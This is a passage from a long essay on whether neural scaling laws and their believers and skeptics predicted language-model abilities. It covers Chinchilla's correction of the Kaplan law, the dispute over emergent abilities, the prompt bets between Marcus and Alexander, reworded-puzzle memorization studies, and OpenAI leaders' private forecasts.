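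"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" treats its law more cautiously than many who later cited it did. It offers no theory to explain the law and warns that this makes it hard to know when to trust it. Its formulas also contradict each other at roughly 10,000 petaflop/s-days and a trillion parameters, where the one based on compute predicts a lower loss than the one based on the amount of training text allows. The paper concludes that the law must fail at or before that point, which it locates only to within a factor of ten, and speculates that a model there might have learned everything reliable that text can teach. By the usual estimate of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, GPT-4 used about 230,000 petaflop/s-days, more than twenty times the compute at that point, and models had kept improving.

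### What Chinchilla corrected

Along with the 2020 law, Kaplan and colleagues advised developers with ten times the compute to make the model about 5.5 times bigger and train it on only 1.8 times as much text. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this looks odd at first, because loss falls faster with text than with size. Kaplan and colleagues reasoned that larger models learn more from each token, so they need fewer tokens to reach the same loss. They concluded that "big models may be more important than big data."

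In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind (2022) found that this was wrong. They trained more than 400 models and concluded that model size and the amount of training text should grow in equal proportion. With ten times the compute, each should grow about 3.2 times.

Much of the earlier error came from the learning rate, which sets how far each training step changes the parameters. Developers usually lower it gradually so that it is small by the end of training. Kaplan's team used the same schedule for every model, so when they measured loss partway through training, the learning rate was still high and the model looked worse than it would have if its schedule had ended there. This distorted their estimate of how much text a model needs. Many of their models also had fewer than 100 million parameters, and the best model size grows a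 little more slowly at larger compute budgets.

Hoffmann and colleagues fitted a new formula, where D is the number of training tokens:

loss = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

The first term is the lowest loss any model can reach. The second is the loss added by limited model size, and the third is the loss added by limited training text. The first term isn't comparable with Kaplan's figures, because the two teams used different text. DeepMind's earlier model Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, so limited size added 0.052 to its loss and limited text added 0.251, almost five times as much.

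To test the formula, DeepMind trained Chinchilla with the same compute as Gopher but a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the text. The formula gave Chinchilla penalties of 0.083 for limited size and 0.163 for limited text, for a total loss of 1.94, compared with 1.99 for Gopher. Chinchilla scored higher than Gopher on nearly every test. It was trained on 20 tokens per parameter, while GPT-3, which OpenAI had designed with the 2020 law in mind, was trained on fewer than two. By DeepMind's figures, the best use of GPT-3's compute would have been a model with about 50 billion parameters instead of 175 billion.

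The correction also largely removes the contradiction that Kaplan's team found. If text grows with the square root of compute, the text formula lets loss fall with an exponent of about 0.048, almost the same as the compute formula's 0.050.

The 2020 law correctly predicted that loss would keep falling, but it was wrong about how to reduce loss with the least compute. That error affected believers' forecasts. Gwern had expected models with trillions of parameters, and Scott Alexander had expected 100 trillion by about 2022. Both might have done better with a law that called for more training text relative to model size.

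### Why loss doesn't settle abilities

Chinchilla's loss was about 3% lower than Gopher's (1.94 versus 1.99), but nobody could have worked out from those two figures how scores on particular tests would change. The MMLU score rose from 60.0% to 67.6%, already higher than the 63.4% that Hypermind's forecasters expected for June 2023. On RACE-h, a reading test from high school exams, the score rose from 71.6% to 82.3%. On PIQA, a test of physical common sense, it stayed at 81.8%. Chinchilla did worse than Gopher on four of the 57 MMLU subjects, including formal logic and college mathematics.

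One reason is that a single skill such as addition, like the right pronoun for Janelle, barely affects the average loss.

Another reason is the way tests are marked. Suppose an answer is five tokens long, the model gets each token right with the same probability, and the marker accepts only a completely correct answer. The chance of a correct answer is then the per-token probability multiplied by itself five times:

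| Accuracy per token | Whole answer correct |
|---|---|
| 50% | 3% |
| 60% | 8% |
| 70% | 17% |
| 80% | 33% |
| 90% | 59% |
| 95% | 77% |

Raising per-token accuracy from 60% to 90% lifts the score from 8% to 59%. Someone watching only the score would see the model go from almost useless to fairly good, even though per-token accuracy improved steadily.

In the scaling believers' best-known paper, Kaplan and colleagues acknowledged that their law did not predict abilities. They wrote that smooth improvements in loss "may hide seemingly qualitative changes in capability," and compared this to economic growth, which can be smooth without showing which technologies are behind it. They left it to later research to find out whether lower loss would bring better results on useful tasks.

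### The dispute over emergent abilities

GPT-3's arithmetic became the standard example of an emergent ability, one that is nearly absent in smaller models and appears, seemingly abruptly, in larger ones. Its accuracy on three-digit addition rose from under 1% to 8% and then to 80% as the model grew. Ganguli and colleagues added two more cases in 2022. Versions of Gopher with fewer than 6 billion parameters scored under 30% on MLMU, close to guessing, while the full model scored 60%. A group of Google models that write code barely improved over a hundredfold increase in size, but the share of correct programs then rose from 6% to 13% when the model roughly doubled from 68 to 138 billion parameters.

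Ganguli and colleagues concluded that "specific model capabilities, inputs, and outputs can't be predicted ahead of time." This conclusion matters more than it would from a skeptic because they all worked at Anthropic and included Kaplan, McCandlish and Amodei, who had done as much as anyone to establish the scaling laws. The group also thought developers might not discover some of a finished model's abilities until a user happened to try the right input.

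Jason Wei and colleagues made the idea famous later in 2022 with *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They argued that nobody could predict such abilities by extrapolating from smaller models. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues disagreed in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), arguing that many of the jumps came from researchers' choice of metric. When they gave partial credit for nearly correct sums, GPT-3's arithmetic scores rose much more smoothly with model size.

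A rough calculation suggests that Schaeffer was largely right about addition. Suppose each answer has three digits and the model gets each digit right independently. A score of 1% then means 22% accuracy per digit, 8% means 43%, and 80% means 93%. Measured this way, the improvement looks far less sudden, though accuracy per digit still more than doubles between the last two models. OpenAI tested no model between 13 and 175 billion parameters, so the graph can't show whether the improvement was sudden or spread over that range.

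But the reply doesn't show that anyone predicted these abilities, because Schaeffer's team chose the smoother metric after seeing the results. To use it in advance, a forecaster in early 2020 would have had to think of testing addition, record small models' accuracy digit by digit and extend that curve. Scoring whole answers as right or wrong is also reasonable for many purposes, since a sum with one wrong digit is useless to an accountant.

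*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) traces a further difficulty in predicting multiple-choice scores to the probability a model gives the wrong options. Suppose a small model gives the correct option 20% and the most likely wrong one 25%. A larger model that gives the correct option 30% will get the question right if the wrong one rises to 28%, but not if it rises to 35%. A forecaster therefore also has to predict how the probabilities of the wrong options will change, which the average loss doesn't show.

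Average scores over many questions are easier to predict than scores on single tasks. Gwern doubted that even averages were predictable, and argued in a comment on *To me GPT-3 feels much (much) closer to my mainline than to* that task results are "wildly jumpy" and barely form a smooth curve when combined. In Gwern's view, the loss curve looks smooth because it averages hundreds or thousands of separate breakthroughs. Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance* fitted S-shaped curves to results from smaller models and checked them against larger models it had set aside. Overall scores on MMLU and on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult tasks, were fairly predictable from compute. Gwern was probably right about single tasks but too pessimistic about averages.

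Researchers were still looking for better formulas to predict task scores in 2025, because the 2020 law did not predict them. *Predicting Task Performance with Context-aware Scaling Laws* (2025) accounts for the context a model receives with its task, and *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) covers tests in which the model must write an answer.

### What OpenAI predicted about GPT-4

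OpenAI came closest to forecasting an ability in advance. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, OpenAI predicted its final loss on the company's own computer code, which wasn't in the training data. The forecast used the formula

loss = aC^b + c

where C is compute, b is negative and c is a floor. OpenAI had fitted the three constants to models trained with no more than a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. The prediction was very accurate.

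The company also forecast results on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, before training finished. It used the logarithm of the pass rate, meaning the share of attempts in which a model solves a problem, and found that the average of this figure follows a smooth law:

average of −log(pass rate) = αC^(−k)

For example, suppose a small model solves a problem in 1% of its attempts, so −log(0.01) is 4.6, and suppose k is 0.25. A thousand times as much compute would divide 4.6 by 1,000^0.25, or about 5.6, which gives 0.82 and a pass rate of 44%. A smooth law can therefore predict a change from near failure to frequent success.

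OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The forecast was very accurate for the third-easiest group and almost as accurate for most of the others, but GPT-4 did worse than OpenAI expected on the easiest group.

These were predictions of an ability, and far better than any outsiders had made. But OpenAI published them only with the results, so no one outside the company can verify when it made them. The method also can't handle problems that the small models never solve, because a pass rate of zero has no logarithm. It can therefore predict improvement on problems that small models sometimes solve, but not the appearance of an ability they show no sign of. OpenAI reported no advance forecast for the bar exam or MMLU, the results that most impressed the public.

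OpenAI also gave an example of a trend that would have misled a forecaster. The Inverse Scaling Prize was a contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse. One of its tasks, hindsight neglect, asks whether taking a gamble was a good decision given the odds, regardless of how it turned out. Earlier models had done worse on this task as they got larger, so extrapolation would have predicted that GPT-4 would do worse still, but GPT-4 reversed the trend. The result was good news for believers in scaling, but it counts against the idea that anyone can forecast an ability just by continuing its curve.

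### Forecasts of particular tests

People outside OpenAI also tried to extrapolate abilities once the GPT-3 paper provided data. In July 2020, a forum post called *Predictions for GPT-N* used GPT-3's results on dozens of tests, each covering eight model sizes, to predict whether each score would level off or keep rising as models grew. The predictions were made mostly by eye, and about half were that the skill would improve little with larger models.

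Later results allow a partial check. In the table, the comparisons with GPT-4 use worked examples in the prompt, but those with Chinchilla don't. The AI2 Reasoning Challenge consists of grade-school science questions and is unrelated to Chollet's ARC puzzles.

| Test | July 2020 forecast | GPT-3 | Later model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | Level off | 79.3% | GPT-4: 95.3% | Wrong |
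| PIQA | Level off | 81.0% | Chinchilla: 81.8% | Right up to 2022 |
| LAMBADA | Level off | 76.2% | Chinchilla: 77.4% | Right up to 2022 |
| AI2 Reasoning Challenge | Keep rising | 51.5% | GPT-4: 96.3% | Right |
| BoolQ | Keep rising | 60.5% | Chinchilla: 83.7% | Right |
| DROP | Unclear | 36.5 | GPT-4: 80.9 | No forecast to score |

This is a respectable record for an informal look at eight points per test, which the post warned readers to treat as only an indication. But the table covers just a few of the tests, and Chinchilla used only about twice as much compute as GPT-3, so it only weakly tested the forecasts that scores would level off. A commenter noted that some of the scores were already close to human level or to 100%, where any score has to level off.

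The post's forecast for RACE-h failed because it was extrapolated along model size, and developers found that training on more text worked better. The post's forecast was that scores would level off, and at first they did. Megatron-Turing NLG, three times the size of GPT-3, scored 47.9%, compared with GPT-3's 46.8%. Then Chinchilla beat the much larger Gopher by more than ten points, in a different prompt format from the earlier tests. The extrapolation may still have been accurate for the effect of size.

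Skeptics also went wrong by extending a disappointing trend. On LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage, doubling the size of the best model had recently added only 1.5 percentage points. Yonatan Bisk and colleagues argued from this that vastly more hardware and data were "not the path forward." Brown and colleagues then reported that GPT-3 beat the record of 68.0% by eight points without examples, and by eighteen with worked examples in the prompt (few-shot learning), which showed that the answer should be exactly one word. Nobody could have predicted the extra ten points by extending a curve of LAMBADA scores.

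Another forum post from 2020, *Extrapolating GPT-N performance*, used a better method. It plotted test scores against loss instead of model size, grouped the tests into eleven categories and rescaled each so that guessing counted as zero. Then it extended the curves and used the 2020 scaling law to estimate how much compute each level of performance would require. Most categories improved at surprisingly similar rates. The exceptions were arithmetic, word scrambling and ANLI, a set of reasoning questions that people had written to fool language models. On the first two, scores stayed flat for small models and then rose very fast.

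GPT-4 later provided a limited test of the approach. By then the curves also included scores from Google's PaLM and used DeepMind's corrected scaling law. On the four tests for which OpenAI had published comparable results, GPT-4's average was on the trend. The model did better than expected on school science questions and worse on DROP and on WinoGrande, the pronoun test. The comparison covered only four tests and relied on an outside estimate of GPT-4's compute, but the result agrees with Epoch AI's finding that averages are more predictable than single tests.

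The 2020 post also predicted that a model with near-perfect scores would be easy to adapt to customer service, scheduling, copy-editing, summarizing papers and writing routine code. That is a good description of what people later used chatbots for. But the post took the list from Cotra's report on AI timelines and gave no date or probability for these uses.

Other comments from 2020 were much less accurate. One reader of *Predictions for GPT-N* commented that a company other than OpenAI would release the next GPT before the end of the year, with one to five trillion parameters. No company released such a model that year. When asked whether they would bet at even odds that the company wouldn't be OpenAI, the reader declined because betting money made them nervous.

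### Who predicted few-shot learning?

All these extrapolations started from GPT-3's results, so none of them could have predicted few-shot learning. Gwern asked the reader who had called GPT-3 predictable for a prediction of few-shot learning from 2018. The reader had none, but replied that this was a much more specific question than whether scores would stay on trend. It is more specific, but anyone who wants to know what a new model will do needs an answer to it.

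Another participant argued that the lack of specific predictions most likely meant that predicting abilities from scale was too hard. An accurate method would be worth a great deal of money, so people who trusted the trends would probably have used one if they had it. The same participant granted that OpenAI had made a prediction of a kind by betting heavily that scale would bring a meaningful overall increase in abilities.

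The GPT-3 paper comes closest to a forecast. Brown and colleagues noted that loss was falling smoothly and that each larger model had brought improvements. They thought it "plausible" that the ability to learn from examples in the prompt would show similarly strong gains. The evidence for this was thin at the time, as GPT-2 had scored only 4% on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, without further training. GPT-3 scored 29.9% with examples in the prompt. The idea was specific and correct, but OpenAI published it without a number and in the same paper as the results. A dated internal memo stating it before the training run would be the best evidence yet that believers foresaw an ability.

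OpenAI's staff would have had little warning of some of GPT-3's results, even from its smaller versions. On ANLI, every version except the largest scored close to chance, so a researcher looking at the scores up to the 13-billion-parameter model would have seen no sign that the largest would do better.

After GPT-3, expectations were higher but still general. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021) reports that several participants in a discussion of GPT-3 expected much larger models to be even better at learning new skills from a few examples. They were right, but they didn't say which skills. One of the most specific forecasts of GPT-4's results on a named exam was a comment about the bar exam by Daniel Martin Katz, a law professor who had been testing GPT-3.5 on it.

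The believers' public predictions were therefore precise about loss but very general about abilities. They correctly expected larger models to be better at most things, which many experts doubted, but none of them is on record before GPT-3 saying what the new abilities would be. Ganguli and colleagues explain that scaling laws make it less risky to invest in a large model even when nobody can say how well it will do on a given task, because lower loss usually brings improvement across many tasks. OpenAI's large investment in GPT-3 is thus good evidence that its leaders expected a better model, but not that they knew it would be able to add. The success of the 2020 scaling law also gives little support to later forecasts that a particular ability, such as designing a weapon or automating research, will arrive by a particular year, because the law predicted only loss.

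## Vague claims and shifting standards

Skeptics were often as vague as believers about what larger models would be able to do. Many claims on both sides contain undefined terms, have no deadline or probability, or concern a method instead of a result. Others seem testable, but once a model passes the test, the debate moves to a harder one.

### Words, dates and methods

In 2019 Ilya Sutskever told The New Yorker that if a machine had enough data and computing power to predict the next word perfectly, "that would be the equivalent of understanding." Gary Marcus quoted this in The Gradient and called it "fundamentally misguided." No experiment could have settled the dispute, because no model predicts perfectly and the two men had not agreed on a test of understanding.

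The term "wall" is just as vague. In March 2022, Marcus wrote that deep learning was hitting a wall. A few months later, in *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?*, he said the wall was whatever wasn't improving with scale. His evidence was BIG-Bench, a collection of tests on which larger models had improved at some tasks but not others. By this definition, one task that doesn't improve with scale is enough to count as a wall, even if models get better at a hundred others.

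Marcus also wrote that he "would be very surprised" if GPT-4 turned out to be reliable. The prediction is about a specific model, but it is no easier to score than Katz's "quite possible."

Claims about methods are even harder to test. In February 2020 Marcus proposed a hybrid of learning and explicit knowledge that "could provide the substrate for a richer, more robust AI." GPT-4's success with a different method doesn't refute him, because the hybrid could have succeeded too.

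### Fifteen prompts and three models

The best-documented case of a shifting standard began with Marcus's GPT-2 examples from January 2020. In June 2022, for a post called *My Bet*, Scott Alexander reran nine of them, all of which GPT-2 had failed, on the latest version of GPT-3. Asked to continue a sentence about four plates with one cookie on each, GPT-2 had given the total as "24, 5 as a topping and 2 as the filling," while GPT-3 gave four.

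Alexander counted between five and seven of the nine as correct, depending on how strictly he graded. One doubtful case was "I grew up in Trenton. I speak fluent…", which both models completed with "Spanish." Marcus wanted "English," but Alexander pointed out that Americans rarely tell each other, in English, that they speak English. When he asked for the first language of someone from Trenton, GPT-3 answered correctly.

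He then tried six prompts that the original GPT-3 had failed in an August 2020 critique by Marcus and Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University. In one, a thirsty person drinks cranberry juice with a teaspoon of grape juice in it. GPT-3 had continued, "You are now dead," while the 2022 version had the person take a sip to check the taste. After GPT-4 came out, a forum user gave it all fifteen prompts, told it to answer briefly, and reported that every answer was correct.

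| Prompts | Model that failed them | GPT-3 in 2022 | GPT-4 in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 from January 2020 | GPT-2: 0 | 5 to 7 | 9 |
| 6 from August 2020 | Original GPT-3: 0 | 4.5 | 6 |

Alexander saw a cycle in this. A company releases an impressive model, and a critic finds trivial tasks it can't do and concludes that those tasks require true intelligence. A year or two later a bigger model does them, and the critic finds new ones. Alexander conceded that if someone fixed one silly habit of ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, a critic could still say that ELIZA wasn't intelligent. He thought Marcus might be right that GPT models lack something essential, but that none of Marcus's examples had shown what it was.

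### How much the reruns prove

Davis and Marcus objected that Alexander had retested only failures, so he could find improvement but not decline. In *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3* (2022), they reran their whole 2020 collection and found that the success rate had risen only from 45% to 50%. Some answers had become worse. For example, when told that six frogs were on a log, two left and three joined, GPT-3 had correctly answered seven in 2020 but answered five in 2022.

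This objection is sound, and the 2020 records show roughly how much it matters. In *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning*, Marcus and Davis (2020) say they first tried their questions on AI Dungeon, a text game that ran on a version of GPT-3, and dropped those it answered sensibly. GPT-3's 45% therefore came from questions that much the same model had already failed. A model with a 45% chance on each prompt would get at least four out of six right about a quarter of the time. GPT-3 had also passed two of Alexander's six in 2020, at a different setting for how randomly it picked words. His 4.5 out of 6 is therefore weak evidence of progress.

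The 50% isn't a good measure either. Marcus and Davis had called their 2020 totals "essentially meaningless" and told researchers not to use the questions to measure progress. They also marked strictly. They failed one answer that sensibly suggested a diner without a soup spoon ask the waiter for one, because it added that a fork or a straw would do if there were no spoons. They acknowledged that the newer model gave far fewer bizarre answers. GPT-4's fifteen out of fifteen is much too high for retesting to explain.

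But GPT-4 might have been trained on the answers. Marcus suggested in *What does it mean when an AI fails?* that OpenAI could have added his examples to its secret training data. Alexander had tested a similar prompt for each of his own and found no sign of this. A reader who reworded a couple of the prompts for GPT-4 got equally good results. Another reader noted that the blog posts about these prompts mostly contained the wrong answers, so training on them wouldn't obviously teach a model the right ones.

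The same doubt applies to GPT-4's exam results. According to MIT Technology Review's *Large language models aren't people*, OpenAI checked for overlap with the training text and used paywalled questions for a medical exam, but such precautions aren't foolproof. Marcus and Davis, discussing a different set of famous examples in Communications of the ACM, said the way to be sure would be to retrain the model without any text that mentions those examples, though they didn't expect anyone to do it.

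Marcus mainly replied that his concern had always been general weaknesses, such as physical reasoning, social reasoning and keeping track of objects, rather than individual prompts. He said his standards hadn't changed since a book he and Davis published in 2019. That's fair, but the same point applies to his own evidence, because fifteen answers, right or wrong, can't show whether a model has a general ability. A forum commenter argued that if some class of problems really will stay hard, somebody should be able to build a benchmark that models keep failing. Chollet's ARC came closest, and models did poorly on it for about five years.

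Critics are still entitled to look for harder tests, because a test sometimes turns out to require less than people thought. In 1979 the writer Douglas Hofstadter expected that a program that could beat a chess grandmaster would also be able to find chess boring. IBM's Deep Blue later beat the world champion, but it could only play chess. A good follow-up test has a stated reason. When a forum user reported that GPT-3 could distinguish sensible questions from nonsense, replying "yo be real" to the nonsense, Davis (2022) suspected that the model was only separating ordinary questions from unusual ones. He predicted that it would give the same reply to clear but unusual questions, and then ran the experiment.

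It is less useful to concede that a model has passed the old tests, then write new ones and keep the same conclusion. In *GPT-4 Can’t Reason*, Arkoudas (2023) called GPT-4's improvement "genuinely impressive" and then introduced 21 new problems. The problems may have been good, but the title makes a claim about reasoning in general. *How AI's critics end up serving the AIs* goes further, accusing Marcus and others of redefining "intelligent" so that matching people's abilities is no longer enough.

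Critics have the opposite complaint. *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (2023) compares testing these systems to the punishment of the Danaides, who had to fill a leaking basin forever. By the time researchers show that one system lacks an ability, people are claiming that a newer one has it.

### Reworded puzzles

Later experiments directly tested the concern about memorization. In *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) took 97 well-known puzzles and changed as little text as possible to make each one trivial. In one original, an island has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons, and when two of different colors meet, both turn the third color. They can never all end up the same color. That would require two of the color counts to reach zero together, but each meeting changes the difference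 between two counts by 0 or 3, and the starting differences are 2, 2 and 4, none of which is divisible by 3. The easy version has 15 purple and 15 yellow chameleons, which can pair off and all turn maroon.

Models that solved the hard puzzles often failed the easy ones because they reused steps from the famous solution. But every model did better when Malek and colleagues moved the easy problem to a new setting, with football fans in place of chameleons. The models could often do the reasoning, but their memory of the original interfered. This supports Marcus on reliability and on the danger of well-known test questions, but not the idea that models have only memorized answers, since they couldn't have memorized the football version.

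*PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) reports the same pattern in 11 models, which were nearly perfect on known puzzles and much worse on altered ones. Prompting them to think in a structured way helped but didn't close the gap.

The problem persists. *The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) removed the trick from 30 riddles. In one original, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and rides out on Friday, because Friday is his horse. In the altered version he rides out on Monday, so there is nothing to explain. Nine models averaged 84.9% on the original riddles and 50.7% on the altered ones, while people scored 50.5% and 80.5%. The better a model could recite a riddle from its opening words, the more likely it was to solve the original and to fail the altered version.

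### Criticism of outdated models

Before ChatGPT's release, Samuel Bowman, a language researcher at New York University, warned in *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021) that his field was underrating its own systems. He traces how people kept citing a 2017 study in which two researchers added misleading sentences to a reading test and the best system they studied fell from 81 points to 39. By 2019 a newer model scored 69 on the same altered test, which cut the error in half. Yet a prize-winning 2020 paper cited the 2017 failure as a fact about "current deep learning systems."

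Bowman also sampled ten conference papers from 2021 that analyzed language models. None examined a model released after summer 2019, and five looked only at BERT, from 2018. Anyone who read this research to find out what models couldn't do was learning about models two or three years old. That lag can make a large difference. On one test of common sense, BERT did slightly worse than guessing, while a 2020 successor called DeBERTa scored 96%.

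He found a different fault in how people cited Bender and Koller. He accepts their argument under some definitions of "meaning," but it implies nothing about how well a model will do on text-only tasks. Other researchers cited it as if it did. One paper used it to justify a new training technique, but that technique also trained the model only on text, so it couldn't have solved the problem they described.

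Bowman attributed much of this to a well-meant reaction against hype. A reader of an early draft suggested that researchers with a new method benefit from making existing ones look bad, and Bowman agreed that his account was a little too charitable. He also thought underclaiming would backfire, because a company that sees a system working will ignore experts who say it understands nothing, and may then ignore their warnings that it is biased.

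He proposes that anyone who reports a failure should state what kind of model failed, whether it was much weaker than the best available, and whether the test was designed to trick it. In the riddle experiment, for example, Fascendini and colleagues tested nine models that were among the best of early 2026, but they ran all of them without the extended reasoning that users can switch on, and they designed the altered riddles to mislead. The result shows a real weakness in quick answers, but it doesn't show how often the same models would fail with extended reasoning or on ordinary questions.

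### What counts as scaling

Alexander gave *My Bet* the subtitle "AI Size Solves Flubs" and described the 2022 model as a bigger GPT-3. Marcus identified it as InstructGPT, OpenAI's name for versions of GPT-3 it had tuned to follow instructions. If so, human feedback may have improved the answers more than size did.

Feedback was one of several additions. In 2022 users found that GPT-3 did much better on some reasoning tests if they added "Let's think step by step" to the prompt. Marcus reports that Davis got this method to fail on his first try by asking when Sally's dead cow would be alive again. GPT-3's step-by-step answer was that a new cow takes nine months to be born, so the dead cow would be alive again in nine months. Developers later trained models to reason at length before answering and gave them tools such as calculators and web search.

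Both camps can claim the results. Believers can say that the step-by-step prompt changed nothing inside the model, so the ability must already have been there, and that Aschenbrenner counted such improvements as part of the trend. Skeptics can reply that if scale had been enough, nobody would have needed those improvements. A model that runs code also combines a neural network with a program that follows fixed rules, which is close to what Marcus had asked for. But the network generates the code and controls when it runs, so believers can claim that success too. Marcus wrote in 2022 that if the first AGI were half language model and half symbolic system, both sides would declare victory.

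He and Alexander did try to put numbers on the disagreement. In June 2022 Alexander gave a 97% chance that by 2030 someone would produce a language model that Marcus admitted was significantly better, and 66% that one would make few or no embarrassing errors in practical reasoning, perhaps beating a 10-year-old. His other three forecasts concerned the first AGI, with no date. They fit inside one another, so we can subtract them to get his full view:

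| How the first AGI comes about | Alexander's probability |
|---|---|
| Descends from GPT-3's kind of deep learning, with no further paradigm shift | 40% |
| Same descent, with a shift other than added symbols | 26% |
| Same descent, with symbolic systems deliberately added | 24% |
| Does not descend from it in any important way | 10% |

Marcus put the chance that AI needs a paradigm shift at 90% and the chance that it needs symbols at 80%. The two men's estimates differ widely, and both deserve credit for stating them. But Marcus complained that "descendant" was too loose, and "paradigm shift" is too loose as well, because training a model to reason before it answers could count as a new paradigm or just as more training.

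Marcus also promised to post a video admitting he was wrong if a "GPT-10" that was just like GPT-3 but bigger could watch whole films and say when to laugh. Google's Gemini already answers questions about YouTube videos, but it isn't simply a bigger GPT-3. No leading developer is building a model that only scales up GPT-3, so Marcus may never have to make the video, however good AI becomes.

The fairest way to score the scaling hypothesis is by its exact wording, "little change of method." GPT-3 is a clear success, since its design had barely changed from GPT-2's. GPT-4 is probably a success too, though OpenAI hid its methods. Models trained to reason count only partly. They support the broader claim that neural networks plus a great deal of computation would keep improving, which many believers also held but seldom stated separately.

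### The same faults among believers

Believers have used "AGI" at least as loosely as skeptics have used "understanding." As Synced reported them, Sutskever's 2018 remarks about near-term AGI included no test for it. Victor Taelin's definition covered only proving theorems, while Alexander's forecasts rely on whatever "most people agree is AGI." A system could meet one of these definitions years before another, so a forecaster who hasn't chosen one in advance can later pick whichever fits the outcome. Standards can also slip on smaller questions, as when Alexander claimed too early that he had won his image bet.

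Claims to have known all along are another problem. Aschenbrenner refers to unnamed "prescient individuals", and Amodei recalls his own early memo. Marcus similarly called his and Davis's record "remarkably good" in 2022, but he judged it by whether general problems remained, so almost any flawed system would have counted in their favor.

### Making a loose claim scoreable

A claim can be scored once it specifies the system, the help that system may have, a task with unpublished questions and an independent marker, a passing score, a deadline and a probability. People can specify some of this informally. The forum thread *What’s the Least Impressive Thing GPT-4 Won’t be Able to Do* collected predictions of what GPT-4 would fail at, and one reply, about chess with pawns that can move any distance, listed the kinds of answer that would count as a success.

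Sutskever said of GPT-2 in October 2019, "Give it the compute, give it the data, and it will do amazing things." He could have made this scoreable by giving, for example, a 70% chance that by the end of 2020 a model with GPT-2's basic design and at least 50 times its compute would get at least 60% of new three-digit additions right without training on the task. GPT-3 got 80.2%, so this forecast would have come true, with a Brier score of 0.09.

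Marcus wrote in 2022 that language models on their own are "inherently weak at understanding the physical and psychological world." He could have made this claim testable by giving an 80% chance that GPT-4, in its first month and without tools, would correctly answer fewer than 80 of 100 new questions about everyday situations. A stranger would write the questions, and most adults would be able to answer at least 95 of them. Nobody ran that test in March 2023, so we can't say whether GPT-4 would have scored below 80.

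## What evidence was public, what was private, and whether place mattered

A forecast can meet every condition for scoring and still be right only because the forecaster had already seen the result. In late 2022, someone who knew GPT-4's test results could have predicted them exactly, and someone who had never seen the model might have come close by extrapolating from public results. Both forecasts would score well, but only the extrapolation would be evidence of a skill that might work again on a model nobody has trained yet.

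A forecaster with better data loses that advantage when the data are published. Better interpretation should still help after that, and it should let a forecaster beat people who had the same evidence or more.

### Who could see what, and when

Most of the dated evidence about private views at OpenAI before 2019 comes from emails that OpenAI (2024) published while fighting a lawsuit by Elon Musk. Musk co-founded OpenAI and resigned as its co-chair in February 2018. Sam Altman, who appears in the table, is another co-founder and later became chief executive. Neuron Makers gives the dates of GPT-2's staged release.

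| Date | Public | Private |
|---|---|---|
| February 2016 | | Sutskever tells Musk that new ideas matter more than large computer clusters |
| June and July 2017 | | Sutskever tells Musk that nearly all progress comes from big, fast experiments |
| December 2017 | Baidu's scaling study | |
| 2017 or 2018 | | Amodei's "big blob of compute" memo |
| May 2018 | OpenAI's "AI and Compute" | |
| December 2018 | | Altman tells Musk of fast progress on language |
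| February 2019 | GPT-2 announcement and samples | OpenAI holds back the full model |
| November 2019 | Full GPT-2 | |
| January 2020 | Scaling law paper | |
| May 2020 | GPT-3 paper, with curves for eight model sizes | |
| From June 2020 | | Selected users try GPT-3 |
| August 2022 | | GPT-4 finishes training |
| December 2022 | ChatGPT is already out | Outside testers have tried GPT-4 |
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | |

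Baidu's study found that errors in translation, language modeling, image recognition and speech recognition fell predictably with more training data. "AI and Compute" measured how fast the largest training runs were growing. Both were public before GPT-2 came out.

### What OpenAI's leaders believed in private

In February 2016 Sutskever didn't sound like a scaling believer. He told Musk that nobody could build AI yet "because we lack key ideas." He wrote that computers might also be too slow, but that there was no way to tell. He thought large clusters were worth having but "play a less important role" than the people who come up with ideas. He also thought the field was doing "pretty badly with language."

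By June 2017 he had changed his mind about hardware. He estimated that 95% of progress came from running big experiments quickly. A large cluster had once been useful mainly for running many small experiments side by side, so a university laboratory could still compete with Google. Researchers had since learned to run a single experiment on hundreds of processors, which let them make it 100 times as large and finish in about the same time. He wanted ten times as many GPUs (the graphics chips used for training) within two months.

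A month later he wrote that neural networks had been right all along and had only lacked modern hardware. But he still listed several missing ideas, such as how to make a system apply familiar concepts in an unfamiliar situation. He compared computers to particle accelerators, arguing that physicists will soon figure out how the universe works once they have a big enough machine, but that cleverness can't make up for one that is too small. This claim is weaker than the scaling hypothesis, because it treats compute as the way to find new methods, not as a substitute for them.

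The July 2017 email also contains dated forecasts, which believers seldom made in public. Sutskever wrote that within three years robotics should be "completely solved," AI should prove a long-standing open theorem and consistently win programming competitions, and there should be convincing chatbots. By July 2020, only the chatbot forecast had arguably come true. GPT-4 was still poor at competitive programming more than two years after the deadline. If we read "should" as an 80% probability and count the chatbots as a success, the four forecasts have a Brier score of 0.49, about twice as bad as answering 50% every time.

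His shorter-term forecasts were mixed. In June 2017 he expected OpenAI to master the one-on-one version of Dota 2 in a month, and its program beat the world's best players two months later. He also promised that within six months a robot hand would solve a Rubik's cube, spin a pen or rotate a pair of balls, but eighteen months later Altman was still planning to show these tricks. Sutskever expected OpenAI to "completely solve" the problem of images altered to fool a neural network by the end of August 2017, but five years later Hypermind's forecasters were still overestimating progress on it.

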